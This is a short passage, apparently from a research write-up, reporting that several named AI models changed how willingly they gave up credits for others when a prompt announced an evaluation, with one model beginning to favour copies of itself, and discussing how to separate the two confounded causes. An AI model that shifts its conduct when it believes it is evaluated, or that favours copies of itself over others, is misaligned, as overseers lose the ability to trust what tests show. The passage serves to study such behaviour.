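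In the evaluation condition, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 became much less willing to give up credits for others. Claude Fable 5.1, which had valued other models' credits as much as its own, began to favour copies of itself. But the prompt both announced an evaluation and gave a scoring rule, so either could have caused these changes. Separating the two would require one prompt that only mentions an evaluation and another that only gives the scoring rule, each tested with reasoning on and off.
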